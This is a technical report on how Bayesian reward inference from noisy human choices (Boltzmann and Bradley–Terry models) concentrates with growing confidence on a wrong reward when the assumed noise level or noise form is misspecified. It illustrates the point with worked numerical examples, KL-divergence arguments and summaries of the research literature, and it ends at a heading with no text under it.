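# Confidently wrong reward posteriors under misspecified models of human noise

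## Inferring a reward by Bayes' rule from noisy human choices

Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Someone takes one road home instead of another, or marks one of two chatbot answers as better, and a computer system treats these choices as evidence about the person's goal. Researchers write the goal as a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the person likes more. Nobody directly observes the true reward, the function that matches what the person actually wants, so the system needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. That assumption has to include noise because people slip, hurry and change their minds.

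Bayes' rule is a standard way to combine the assumption with the evidence. It starts with a hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions under consideration, and a prior, which is the probability of each one before any choices are observed. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice if a given reward were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives the posterior, which is the updated probability of each reward.

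*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates reward inference with a robot that has to learn how a person feels about walking on a rug. In a simplified version, the person can walk around the rug or over it, and the robot considers three possible rewards: the route around is worth one point more than the route over, the same, or one point less. Its prior gives all three equal probability. The robot then sees the person walk around the rug twice.

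| Reward | Prior | Likelihood of walking around | Posterior after one walk | Posterior after two walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around is better by 1 | 33% | 73% | 49% | 62% |
| No difference | 33% | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| Over is better by 1 | 33% | 27% | 18% | 8% |

The posterior is still wide after two walks, which is reasonable because a person who doesn't care about the rug would go around it twice in a row one time in four. Everything the robot learned came through the likelihood column. The percentages in that column come from a human model, which is the assumed probability of each human choice given a reward, and not from data.

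### The Boltzmann model

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this scheme to inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward from an agent's actions. Earlier methods looked for a single reward function that explained the behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical problem contains too little information to determine one. In their small example, an expert keeps returning to the same part of a four-state world, and at least three kinds of reward explain this behaviour, each placing the high value on a different state. They therefore put a prior on rewards and computed a posterior.

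Their human model makes better actions exponentially more likely. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still use the same model and write out its normalizing sum. For a person in situation s with possible actions a₁ to aₖ, it reads

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [exp(β Q(s, a₁)) + … + exp(β Q(s, aₖ))]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. This model of the person's choices is the Boltzmann model for demonstrations. The coefficient β sets how closely the choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes close to always taking the best action. Ramachandran and Amir counted among the advantages of their method that the person does not have to be infallible.

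A comparison is the same model with two options. If the person sees outcomes A and B and picks one, then

P(A over B | r) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))] = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. The likelihoods in the rug example are σ(1), σ(0) and σ(−1), so the robot was assuming β = 1.

The formula has some theoretical support, though less than its popularity suggests. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from two main axioms about the choice probabilities. The first is that better options must be more likely. The second is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options available. The derivation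 needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the second axiom, so the derivation gives no particular reason to use the logistic curve for pairwise comparisons. Pitis also presents the axioms as a rule for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of how people choose.

Developers commonly teach language models what people prefer through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to score responses so as to maximize the Bradley–Terry likelihood of those comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, gives the formula without a β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that omitting this coefficient amounts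 to setting it to 1. Training usually produces a point estimate, one score per response, with no posterior, largely because the exact posterior is often intractable and maximum likelihood scales better to large problems. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites several Bayesian versions that place a prior directly on the Bradley–Terry scores.

### Noise level and noise form

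A model of human choices can be wrong about the level of the noise or its form. The level is the value of β. The form is everything else about the randomness: whether the curve is logistic, whether the noise is equal across questions, and whether choices are independent of each other.

Suppose a woman strongly prefers tea to coffee but gets tea on only 70% of her visits to a vending machine, because its labels are worn and she often presses the wrong button. If her real noise level is β = 0.5, her reward difference between tea and coffee is 0.85/0.5, or about 1.7, since σ(0.85) is about 0.70. A system that assumes a careful chooser with β = 2 would infer from the same 70% that the difference is 0.85/2, or about 0.42. It would correctly infer that she prefers tea but underestimate the strength of her preference by a factor of four. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement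 Learning* (2026) states the general rule that assuming the wrong noise level is equivalent to observing a person with a rescaled reward, provided that the rescaled reward is among those the system considers.

An error in the form of the noise model can be harder to spot. A café customer likes soup and salad equally and orders each half the time. The café adds a second soup, almost identical to the first. She still orders salad half the time and splits the other half between the soups. Under the Boltzmann model, three equally good dishes would each get a third of her orders. To match her orders, the model must give salad a higher reward than either soup, by ln 2/β (0.69 at β = 1), even though she has no such preference. Changing β alters the size of this false preference but not its direction. Pitis names similar and correlated options as the case where the requirement behind the Boltzmann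 formula fails.

Another error in the form of the noise model, and probably a common one, is assuming that a person is equally noisy in every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues observe that demonstrating a task is often much harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so the same person may be noisy in demonstrations and reliable in comparisons. Earlier systems typically used a single fixed β for both.

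### Misspecified models and KL divergence

A human model is misspecified when no reward in the hypothesis space makes it match the real distribution of choices, or when only a wrong reward does. In the vending machine example, only a wrong reward produces a match. In the café example, no reward does if the data include orders from before and after the new soup arrived, because the old menu requires a reward difference of zero and the new menu requires ln 2/β.

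When no reward matches, some still come closer than others, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how close. It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with a model instead of the real distribution. With two outcomes, where the real probability of one outcome is p and the model's is q,

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the woman who gets tea 70% of the time, a reward loses no expected log-likelihood only if the model predicts exactly 70% under it. A reward under which the model predicts 90% loses 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 per visit. A reward under which it predicts 60% loses about 0.022. The 90% prediction is off by twice as many percentage points as the 60% prediction, but its loss is about seven times as large.

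The divergence averages over what the person really does, which is why *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses this direction of it to measure the error in a human model. A model that gives zero probability to something people sometimes do has an infinite divergence. Because the divergence compares predicted choices rather than rewards, the system that assumed β = 2 at the vending machine can reach a divergence of exactly zero while its estimate of how much the woman wants tea is wrong by a factor of four. As choices accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the reward with the smallest divergence, whether or not that is the true one.

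### Too little data, ambiguous behaviour and a wrong human model

An inferred reward can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the human model, the simplest being too little data. After observing two walks around the rug, the robot still assigns 8% probability to the reward under which the person prefers to walk over it. More walks would resolve this uncertainty.

Ambiguity is different because more of the same data cannot remove it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call it partial identifiability when several rewards predict the same behaviour. Adding ten points to every outcome changes no prediction of the Bradley–Terry model, so comparisons cannot show whether the ten points are there. This ambiguity is harmless, but others are not. In the rug world of Jeon and colleagues, both routes in a comparison end at the goal,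 so the person's answer carries no information about how much the goal matters. Skalse and Abate note, citing earlier work, that observing the person in other environments can reduce such ambiguity. Without such observations, a correct posterior remains spread over the rewards that fit equally well.

A system with a wrong human model misreads people's choices, even when they are plentiful and informative. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper and larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts, and each repeat purchase strengthens that conclusion. The robot in this example is wrong about which options she considered, but a wrong noise model leads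 to false inferences in the same way.

Researchers who study wrong human models usually set ambiguity aside. Hong and colleagues call it orthogonal to their question and assume that the data identify the true reward. Separating these problems is useful because their remedies differ, and because a wrong human model can make a posterior increasingly certain of a false reward as observations accumulate, whereas scarce data and ambiguity do not. This report concerns human models that are wrong about noise.

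### The case for keeping a posterior

Researchers had good reasons to expect a posterior to be safer than a point estimate. Bajgar and colleagues trace the idea to Stuart Russell's proposal that a beneficial AI system should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. A point estimate discards this uncertainty, but a system with a posterior can use it to choose actions that do acceptably under every reward that is still plausible, and to direct its questions to where the uncertainty matters most. For language models, *RewardUQ* describes methods that penalize or filter out responses with uncertain scores, so that training does not push the model toward responses that the reward model overrates. Ramachandran and Amir proved that acting optimally for the average reward under the posterior minimizes the expected loss from having the wrong reward.

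That expectation is an average over the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the posterior, which depends on the likelihood. *Priors Matter* (2025), a paper on Bayesian reinforcement learning, states that with a wrong likelihood, the posterior contracts incorrectly and its credible sets (the ranges that hold a stated share of its probability) are incorrect too, even with unlimited data. In the rug example, the robot's confidence depends directly on the noise it assumes. With β = 1, a single walk around the rug cut the probability that the person prefers to walk over it from 33% to 18%. The same walk would have cut it to 3% if the robot had assumed β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues argue that, in the Boltzmann model generally, a higher assumed β concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards.

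Steinhardt and Evans published an early warning about this problem in 2017. In their main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. A system infers how much she values finishing, given a fixed cost of doing the work. It models her as optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. An optimal person would do the task on the first day or never, so each day of waiting counts as evidence that Alice does not care. After six days, the posterior puts very high probability on finishing being worth less to her than the work costs. Then she does the task, and the posterior mean returns to roughly where it began, because the whole sequence fits the model only if she is very noisy. A second model, which allows for the human tendency to overweight immediate costs, never puts high probability on her not caring.

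The system inferred the noise level β together with the reward, but this did not prevent the confident error on day six, because Alice's delay was systematic and the first model allowed only for random noise.

Steinhardt and Evans also explain why accurate predictions are weak evidence that a system has inferred the right goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A system that infers the right goal but has small mistakes elsewhere in its model of the person may well predict fewer.

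## Why the posterior settles on the reward closest in KL divergence

The closest reward, θ†, is the one whose predicted choices have the smallest KL divergence from the real ones. Statisticians call it the pseudo-true parameter. Bayes' rule and the law of large numbers are enough to explain why a posterior usually concentrates on it. The argument is easiest to follow with two rewards.

### The odds between two rewards

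Call the rewards r and s, and the observed choices x₁ to xₙ. The rescaling factor in Bayes' rule is the same for both rewards, so it cancels in the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product of prior odds and likelihood ratios into a sum:

log posterior odds of r against s = log prior odds + ln[P(x₁ | r)/P(x₁ | s)] + … + ln[P(xₙ | r)/P(xₙ | s)]

In the rug example, each walk around the rug adds ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, to the log odds of "around is better by 1" against "over is better by 1". Two walks therefore gave the two rewards posterior probabilities of 62.4% and 8.4%, a ratio of about e².

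Suppose now that the choices are independent draws from one distribution p₀, the real distribution of the person's choices. By the law of large numbers, the average of the n terms approaches its expected value under p₀. Putting p₀ into each term shows what that value is:

ln[P(x | r)/P(x | s)] = ln[p₀(x)/P(x | s)] − ln[p₀(x)/P(x | r)]

Averaged over real choices, the first part on the right is the KL divergence for s, or K(s), and the second is the divergence for r, or K(r). After n choices, then,

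log posterior odds of r against s ≈ log prior odds + n × [K(s) − K(r)]

The odds in favour of the reward with the smaller divergence grow exponentially. Random variation in the observed choices shifts the sum by an amount that grows only as √n, so the term proportional to n eventually dominates. The prior contributes a constant, which can delay the outcome but cannot change it unless the prior gives one of the rewards zero probability.

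This argument doesn't depend on whether either reward is true. It depends on the real choices only through p₀, and on each reward only through the choices that the model predicts under it. When the human model is correct, the true reward has a divergence of zero and no other reward can have a lower one, which is why Bayes' rule recovers the true reward in the ordinary case. When the model is wrong, the true reward can have a positive divergence, and the posterior comes to favor any reward with a smaller divergence over it.

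The argument also holds for any finite list of rewards, because the probability of each reward other than θ† shrinks exponentially relative to that of θ†, so the sum of those probabilities also goes to zero. It holds when the questions vary too, provided that the system draws them independently from a fixed pool. The divergence is then an average over questions, weighted by how often the system asks each one.

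### A worked example with the wrong noise level

Suppose a person prefers X to Y by 1 unit but chooses very noisily, at β = 0.1, so she picks X with probability σ(0.1), or 52.5%. A system assumes that she chooses carefully, at β = 5, and gives two rewards equal prior probability. The true reward is "X better by 1", and the false one is "Y better by 0.02", which reverses her preference.

| Reward | Predicted choice of X at the assumed β = 5 | KL divergence | Predicted choice of X at the correct β = 0.1 | KL divergence |
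|---|---|---|---|---|
| X better by 1 (true) | 99.33% | 1.6899 | 52.50% | 0 |
| Y better by 0.02 (false) | 47.50% | 0.0050 | 49.95% | 0.0013 |

The divergences follow from the formula for two outcomes. For the true reward at β = 5, it gives 0.525 ln(0.525/0.9933) + 0.475 ln(0.475/0.0067), or about 1.69. For the false reward, it gives 0.525 ln(0.525/0.475) + 0.475 ln(0.475/0.525), or about 0.005. The false reward therefore gains about 1.68 nats (units of log-likelihood under natural logarithms) per comparison, which multiplies the odds by about 5.4.

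The false reward gains only from the choices of Y. Each choice of X moves the log odds towards the true reward by ln(0.9933/0.4750), or 0.74, while each choice of Y moves them towards the false reward by ln(0.5250/0.0067), or 4.36. This person picks Y almost half the time, but at β = 5 a person who prefers X by a whole unit would pick it only about once in 149 comparisons, so each Y is strong evidence against the true reward under the system's model.

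After 10 comparisons, the false reward leads if she has picked Y at least twice, since 2 × 4.36 is more than 8 × 0.74. If she has picked Y only once, it trails, since 4.36 is less than 9 × 0.74. She never picks Y with probability 0.525¹⁰, or 0.16%, and picks it exactly once with probability 10 × 0.525⁹ × 0.475, or 1.44%. The false reward is ahead in the remaining 98.4% of datasets. The same calculation for other numbers of comparisons gives the following.

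| Comparisons | Average log odds for the false reward | The same as odds | Datasets in which the false reward leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 5 to 1 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 5.05 | 160 to 1 | 85.5% |
| 5 | 8.42 | 4,600 to 1 | 96.0% |
| 10 | 16.85 | 21 million to 1 | 98.4% |
| 20 | 33.70 | 430 trillion to 1 | 99.96% |

A strong prior would not help for long. If the system began with odds of a million to one in favour of the true reward, that lead of 13.8 nats would disappear after nine comparisons on average.

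With the correct β, evidence accumulates far more slowly because the model makes similar predictions under both rewards: it predicts X 52.5% of the time under the true reward and 49.95% under the false one. The true reward therefore gains only 0.0013 nats per comparison. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which takes about 3,500 comparisons on average. Even then, the true reward would still trail in about 6% of datasets. After 10 comparisons, no sequence of choices could move the odds beyond 1.7 to 1 in either direction, so the system would correctly remain undecided. The wrong noise level changed which reward the posterior favored and made evidence seem to accumulate about 1,300 times as fast.

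The system infers the wrong direction partly because its hypothesis space is limited. If it had also considered "X better by 0.02", the model would have predicted X with probability σ(5 × 0.02), which is exactly the real 52.5%. That reward would have zero divergence and would beat both others. The system would then be right that the person prefers X, but wrong about the strength of that preference by a factor of 50.

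### Equally close rewards

When two rewards have the same divergence, the odds formula doesn't determine which one the posterior favors. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, on where the prior puts its probability and on the real distribution of the observations. In the standard result for a correct model, the set contains only the true value. When the model is wrong, the set may contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges to a fixed distribution over them.

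For example, suppose the person in the rug world does not care about the rug and takes each route half the time, but the robot considers only "around is better by 1" and "over is better by 1", at β = 1. Both rewards have a divergence of 0.12. Each walk raises or lowers the log odds by 1 with equal probability, so the log odds follow a random walk. Their typical distance from zero after n steps is √n, but they keep returning to zero. One of the two rewards has more than 99% of the posterior in about 62% of datasets after 100 walks, and in about 96% after 10,000. With more data, the posterior will eventually switch to the other reward, and later switch back.

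The robot is nearly certain most of the time, although the data favour neither reward.

Exact ties are presumably rare in practice, but near ties behave like them for a long time. If the person takes the route around 50.05% of the time, the reward that favours it gains 0.001 nats per walk on average. But each walk moves the log odds by 1 in one direction or the other, so the accumulated gain becomes as large as the random variation only after about a million walks. Until then, a confident posterior may well favour the reward with the larger KL divergence.

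### Infinitely many rewards

A realistic hypothesis space contains infinitely many rewards, such as one for every possible value of a reward difference. Comparing rewards in pairs is then not enough to prove concentration, for two reasons. First, a continuous prior gives every single reward probability zero, including θ†, so concentration has to mean that the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ†, however small, approaches 1. Second, the law of large numbers applies to each reward separately. Among infinitely many rewards, there may be some at any sample size that fit the data much better by chance than they will fit later data.

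*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) closes both gaps with one condition each. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single real distribution P₀, and that the model contains a distribution P* with finite and minimal KL divergence from P₀. It also requires the ratio of any other density in the model to the density of P* to have a finite average under P₀. The result concerns a sequence of distances εₙ that shrinks to zero slowly enough that nεₙ² keeps growing.

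The prior-mass condition requires the prior to put enough probability near P*. Specifically, the prior must give probability at least exp(−Lnεₙ²), for some constant L, to the set of distributions whose average log-likelihood is at most εₙ² below that of P* and whose log-likelihood ratio to P* has a mean square of at most εₙ².

The entropy condition limits how many other distributions could fit the data by chance. At any distance beyond εₙ, it must be possible to sort the distributions roughly that far from P* into at most exp(nεₙ²) convex groups. A statistical test must be able to tell each group apart from P* with an error probability that falls exponentially in n. If both conditions hold, the total posterior probability of the distributions further than Mεₙ from P* goes to zero for any sufficiently large constant M.

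The review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) gives a simpler version without a rate. This version requires only that the prior give some probability to every such neighbourhood of P* and that the number of groups stay finite at every distance. The review also cites simulations in which a posterior did not settle even on the closest distribution because the model was not convex, a problem that motivates some of the work on tempered posteriors.

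Kleijn and van der Vaart did not find it surprising that the posterior settles near the point of minimal divergence, because the likelihood is highest there and the posterior follows the likelihood. The hard part was to establish how fast the posterior gets there and which measure of distance to use. For reward inference, it matters that P* in their result is a distribution of observations. If the model predicts the same choices under several rewards, the theorem shows that the posterior settles on those predictions but does not single out one of the rewards.

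The closest point can also be a correct answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart show this for regression, which estimates a curve from noisy measurements. A Bayesian who assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors have some other distribution, because the normal likelihood penalizes squared error, and the mean of the measurements minimizes the average squared error whatever the shape of the noise. Such recovery isn't guaranteed for models of choice, as the vending machine example showed.

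Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model generated the data. It found that exponential models are well behaved under mild assumptions. In these models, the log-likelihood is a parameter times a summary of the data, minus a term that depends only on the parameter. The Bradley–Terry model for one repeated comparison is an exponential model with β times the reward difference as its parameter. The two-reward example is consistent with this, since the second table shows that the chance that the posterior favours the more distant reward shrinks quickly as comparisons accumulate.

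### Bradley–Terry comparisons

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the Bradley–Terry model makes it easy to rule out that a reward far from θ† fits the data better by chance. In this case, the model's log-loss (minus the log-likelihood) is a convex function of the weights. So if the average loss on the data is higher at every point on a small sphere centred on θ† than at θ† itself, it is also higher everywhere outside the sphere.

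Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use this property to prove concentration for a method that personalizes language models. They start from a library of models, each trained to do well on one reward dimension, such as the coherence of a story or its use of imagery. A user compares pairs of outputs, and the method infers how much weight the user gives to each dimension. It then merges the models in proportion to the posterior mean of the weights. The human model is

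P(first output chosen) = σ(w · d / τ)

Here w is the vector of weights, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and d is the vector of score differences between the two outputs, rescaled so that its largest entry is 1 in absolute value. The temperature τ corresponds to 1/β. The method infers τ together with the weights, so it does not assume a fixed noise level that could be wrong, but it can still assume the wrong form of noise.

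Their proposition allows the human model to be misspecified, and it has four conditions:

- The comparisons are independent and come from the same distribution.
- The score differences vary in every direction, so that no combination of weights is invisible to the data.
- The expected log-loss reaches its minimum at some permitted w and τ. This fails, for example, for a user who chooses at random, because the loss then keeps falling as τ goes to infinity.
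- The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood in the space of weights and temperatures.

Under these conditions, the point of minimum loss is unique. The posterior concentrates on it with probability 1, and the posterior mean of the weights converges to the weights at that point. Shen and colleagues also show that the expected log-loss equals the average KL divergence between the user's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, plus a constant. The reward that minimizes the loss is therefore the closest one in the sense of the odds argument. If the user follows the Bradley–Terry model with some weights and temperature, the closest reward is the true one.

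The proof also bounds how fast the posterior concentrates around θ†. Let η be the smallest amount by which the expected loss on the sphere exceeds the expected loss at θ†. Once there are enough comparisons that every average loss inside the sphere is within η/8 of its expected value, every reward outside the sphere has an average loss at least 3η/4 higher than that of θ†. Rewards in a much smaller ball around θ† have average losses less than 3η/8 higher. The posterior probability outside the sphere is therefore at most exp(−3nη/8) divided by the prior probability of the small ball. With η = 0.01 and a prior probability of 0.001 for the ball, the bound falls below 1% after about 3,100 comparisons.

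Shen and colleagues note that the proposition does not directly cover their experiments, where the pairs come from a finite shared pool and may have inputs or outputs in common. It gives no error estimate for samples as small as theirs, which have up to 100 comparisons per simulated user in the main results. They also point out that under misspecification the closest reward depends on the pool of comparisons. Two systems that ask the same person different questions could therefore end up with posteriors concentrated on different weights, even with unlimited data.

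*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) uses convexity more generally, covering any model whose log-loss is convex in its parameters, combined with a prior whose logarithm is concave. The log-likelihood need not be smooth, as long as the expected loss has continuous second derivatives and positive curvature near θ†, and the gradient of the loss there has a finite mean square. The posterior then concentrates on θ† and approaches a known limiting shape.

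Brunel uses the word "misspecified" more narrowly than Kleijn and van der Vaart do, for cases where the data come from some member of the model family but the prior excludes that member. This definition leaves out a wrong noise form, but it covers a wrong noise level when the prior limits the size of the reward difference. For example, the system might assume β = 5 for the person who picks X 52.5% of the time, this time with a uniform prior over reward differences between 0.5 and 2 in favour of X. The difference that would reproduce her choices at β = 5 is 0.02, which is outside that range, so the posterior concentrates near the closest permitted value, 0.5. After 100 comparisons, about 95% of its probability typically lies between 0.5 and 0.515. This nearly rules out the true difference of 1, even though that value is well inside the prior's range.

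### Tracking the true reward over 181 trajectories

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured how the posterior probability of the true reward changes when the human model is wrong in another way. Most reward inference methods assume a stationary person, whose way of choosing does not change over time. Giles and Chan simulated people who were still learning about their environment, and gave a system the wrong assumption about whether the person was learning.

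The environment was a 5 by 5 grid with one hole and two reward squares. Each reward square could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the prior treated the 25 possible rewards as equally likely. Moves sometimes went sideways instead of in the chosen direction, and the main results are averages over three probabilities of this (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6). One simulated person was stationary and followed the Boltzmann model. The other was a Q-learner, which started with a value estimate of zero for every action in every square, chose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to those estimates, and updated them after each trajectory. Both used β = 2, and the system always assumed the correct β.

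Giles and Chan did 150 runs in which the system modeled a learner as stationary, and 150 in which it modeled a stationary person as a learner. In both cases, the average posterior probability of the true reward after 181 trajectories was barely above its initial 4%.

The learner's first trajectories show how the mismatch leads to errors. With all estimates at zero, the learner moves at random, so its first trajectory carries no information about its reward. A system that assumes a person with a fixed policy interprets the same wandering as a series of deliberate, if noisy, choices. Giles and Chan computed a posterior from each trajectory on its own, and these posteriors did worst for the earliest trajectories and improved as the learner approached the behaviour the system expected. Giles and Chan see this as a reason for the common practice of letting people get used to a task before data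 collection begins.

The experiment is stronger evidence of failure to learn than of false confidence. The average would be about 4% if every posterior had stayed flat, but also if every posterior had become certain of a single reward and had picked the right one in about one run out of 25. The reported averages cannot distinguish these cases, although the odds argument makes a flat posterior after 181 trajectories seem unlikely, since the divergences of all 25 rewards would have to be almost equal.

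The theorems also require choices to come from one fixed distribution, and a learner's do not. If the learner came to behave exactly like the stationary person, later trajectories would favour the true reward and eventually outweigh the early ones. Giles and Chan expect this convergence in simple environments but do not guarantee it, because a learner may explore too little. In any case, 181 trajectories were not enough to raise the probability of the true reward much above its prior.

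Smaller errors in the model of learning did much less harm. In a further experiment, the simulated person was always a learner, and the system modeled them as one but could assume the wrong value of λ. This parameter, between 0 and 1, sets how much learners rely on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than on their current estimates. When the person's λ was 0.5, the true reward ended with at least 20% of the posterior probability for every assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as treating the learner as stationary.

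## Which reward is closest, and how far it can be from the true one

The distance between the closest reward and the true one depends on how the human model is wrong. An error in the noise level alone can be harmless, but noise that differs between questions can reverse the order of two options, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the reversal.

### When a wrong noise level is harmless

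As in the vending machine example, assuming the wrong noise level only rescales the inferred reward if the system can infer a reward of any scale. If the person's real noise level is β and the system assumes β′, the closest reward is the true one multiplied by β/β′. This reward ranks all the options correctly and preserves the ratio between any two differences in reward. It therefore works as well as the true reward for a system that only has to pick the best option, or the best gamble among options.

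The same is true of demonstrations. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) compare rewards by how they rank policies, which are rules for acting in every situation. They prove that, with unlimited data, a system using the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. No other error in the model comes with this guarantee. In their theorem, β can depend on what the person wants, but for any one person it must be the same in every situation.

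They also consider a weaker goal, that the inferred reward should have the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model achieves this whenever, in each situation, the person takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best actions most often. The noise can vary between situations and need not be logistic. However, the theorem requires that some reward reproduce the person's behaviour exactly.

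A wrong β is harmful when the system cannot freely rescale the reward, as when the scale is fixed. The system at the vending machine inferred that the woman prefers tea to coffee by 0.42, when the true difference was 1.7. If the machine runs out of tea, a robot could fetch some from another floor, but the trip is known to lower the reward by one unit. The trip is worthwhile under the true reward but not under the inferred one, so the robot brings her coffee. A finite hypothesis space can cause a worse error. In the two-reward example, the correctly rescaled reward was missing from the list, and the closest reward on the list reversed the person's preference.

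Pooling several types of feedback under one β can also reverse a preference. Suppose a man values a tidy kitchen at 1 and dinner on time at 2. A household robot learns about tidiness from comparisons, which he answers carefully (β = 3), and about dinner from demonstrations, which he finds harder (β = 1). He chooses a tidy kitchen over an untidy one with probability σ(3), or 95%, and dinner on time over a late one with probability σ(2), or 88%. A robot that assumes β = 1 for both types infers that tidiness is worth 3 and dinner on time is worth 2, so it prioritizes tidying. Its model still fits all the data perfectly, because each type of feedback concerns a different part of the reward and so each part can be rescaled separately.

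### Three options with unequal noise

When noise differs between questions about the same options, usually no reward fits perfectly, and the closest one is a compromise. Suppose a person compares three answers to a medical question. A is long, detailed and the best of the three, but hard to check. B is short and correct. C contains an obvious mistake. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The person's noise level is about 0.2 in comparisons that involve A and about 3 when comparing B with C. A therefore beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time.

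A system fits the Bradley–Terry model with a single β. Only reward differences matter, so C's reward can be set to zero. The assumed β can be set to 1, because any other value would only rescale the result. If the model predicts that an option wins with probability σ(x) and it really wins with probability p, then the expected log-likelihood is p ln σ(x) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(x)), and its derivative with respect to x is p − σ(x). With equal numbers of each question, the fitted rewards a and b for A and B satisfy two score equations, which set the derivatives for a and b to zero:

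[0.55 − σ(a − b)] + [0.60 − σ(a)] = 0

[0.45 − σ(b − a)] + [0.95 − σ(b)] = 0

The solution is a = 1.06 and b = 1.43, so the closest reward puts B first.

| Comparison | Real share | Share predicted by the closest reward |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 41% |
| A beats C | 60% | 74% |
| B beats C | 95% | 81% |

This follows from the equations, which require each option's predicted number of wins to equal its actual number. In a round of three questions, A wins 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15 times on average, and B wins 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 times. Any reward that ranked A at least as high as B would predict at least as many wins for A as for B, so it could not match these totals. B has more wins because it beats C 95% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. A system with a single β infers from these rates that B is far better than C and A is only slightly better than C, so B must be much better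 than A. This inference outweighs the direct evidence from the A–B question.

On each question, the majority favours the truly better option, which resembles the condition in the weaker theorem of Skalse and Abate. The theorem doesn't apply here because no reward reproduces all three percentages. Their log odds are 0.20 for A over B, 2.94 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C. In a Bradley–Terry model with one β, the first two would add up to the third.

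The closest reward has an average divergence of 0.059 per comparison. The true reward has a divergence of at least 0.117, however it is rescaled, so the odds against it reach 100 to 1 after about 80 comparisons on average. Among all rewards that rank A at least as high as B, the lowest divergence is 0.067, and the odds against that reward reach 100 to 1 after about 600 comparisons.

### How the mix of questions changes the answer

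These results assume equal numbers of each question. If the system asks A–B k times as often as each of the other two, the first bracket in each score equation is multiplied by k. At the point where the order changes, a and b are equal, so the model predicts 50% for A–B and the same probability s for A–C and B–C. The equations then become

0.05k = s − 0.60

0.05k = 0.95 − s

Adding them gives 0.1k = 0.35, so k = 3.5. The fit ranks A first only if the system asks about A–B more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

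| Mix of A–B, A–C and B–C questions | Fitted A | Fitted B | Fitted C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.06 | 1.43 | 0 | B |
| 3.5 : 1 : 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 | tie |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 0 | A |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 | A |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | 0.41 | 2.94 | 0 | B |

Asking about A versus B more often restores the order but not the sizes of the gaps. As k grows without limit, the gap between A and B approaches 0.20 and the gap between B and C approaches 1.14, although the true gaps are equal.

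The last two mixes leave out one pair each, so the model can fit the remaining percentages exactly. Without the B–C pair, the remaining comparisons all have the same noise level, and the system recovers the true reward up to scale. Without the A–B pair, it rates B about seven times as good as A. Both fits have a divergence of zero, so a developer could not tell from the quality of the fit which one to trust.

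Shen and colleagues noted this dependence for their own method, and the three-option example shows that the mix of questions alone can determine which option ranks highest. A system that picks its own questions also influences which reward it becomes certain of.

### A target that does not depend on the mix

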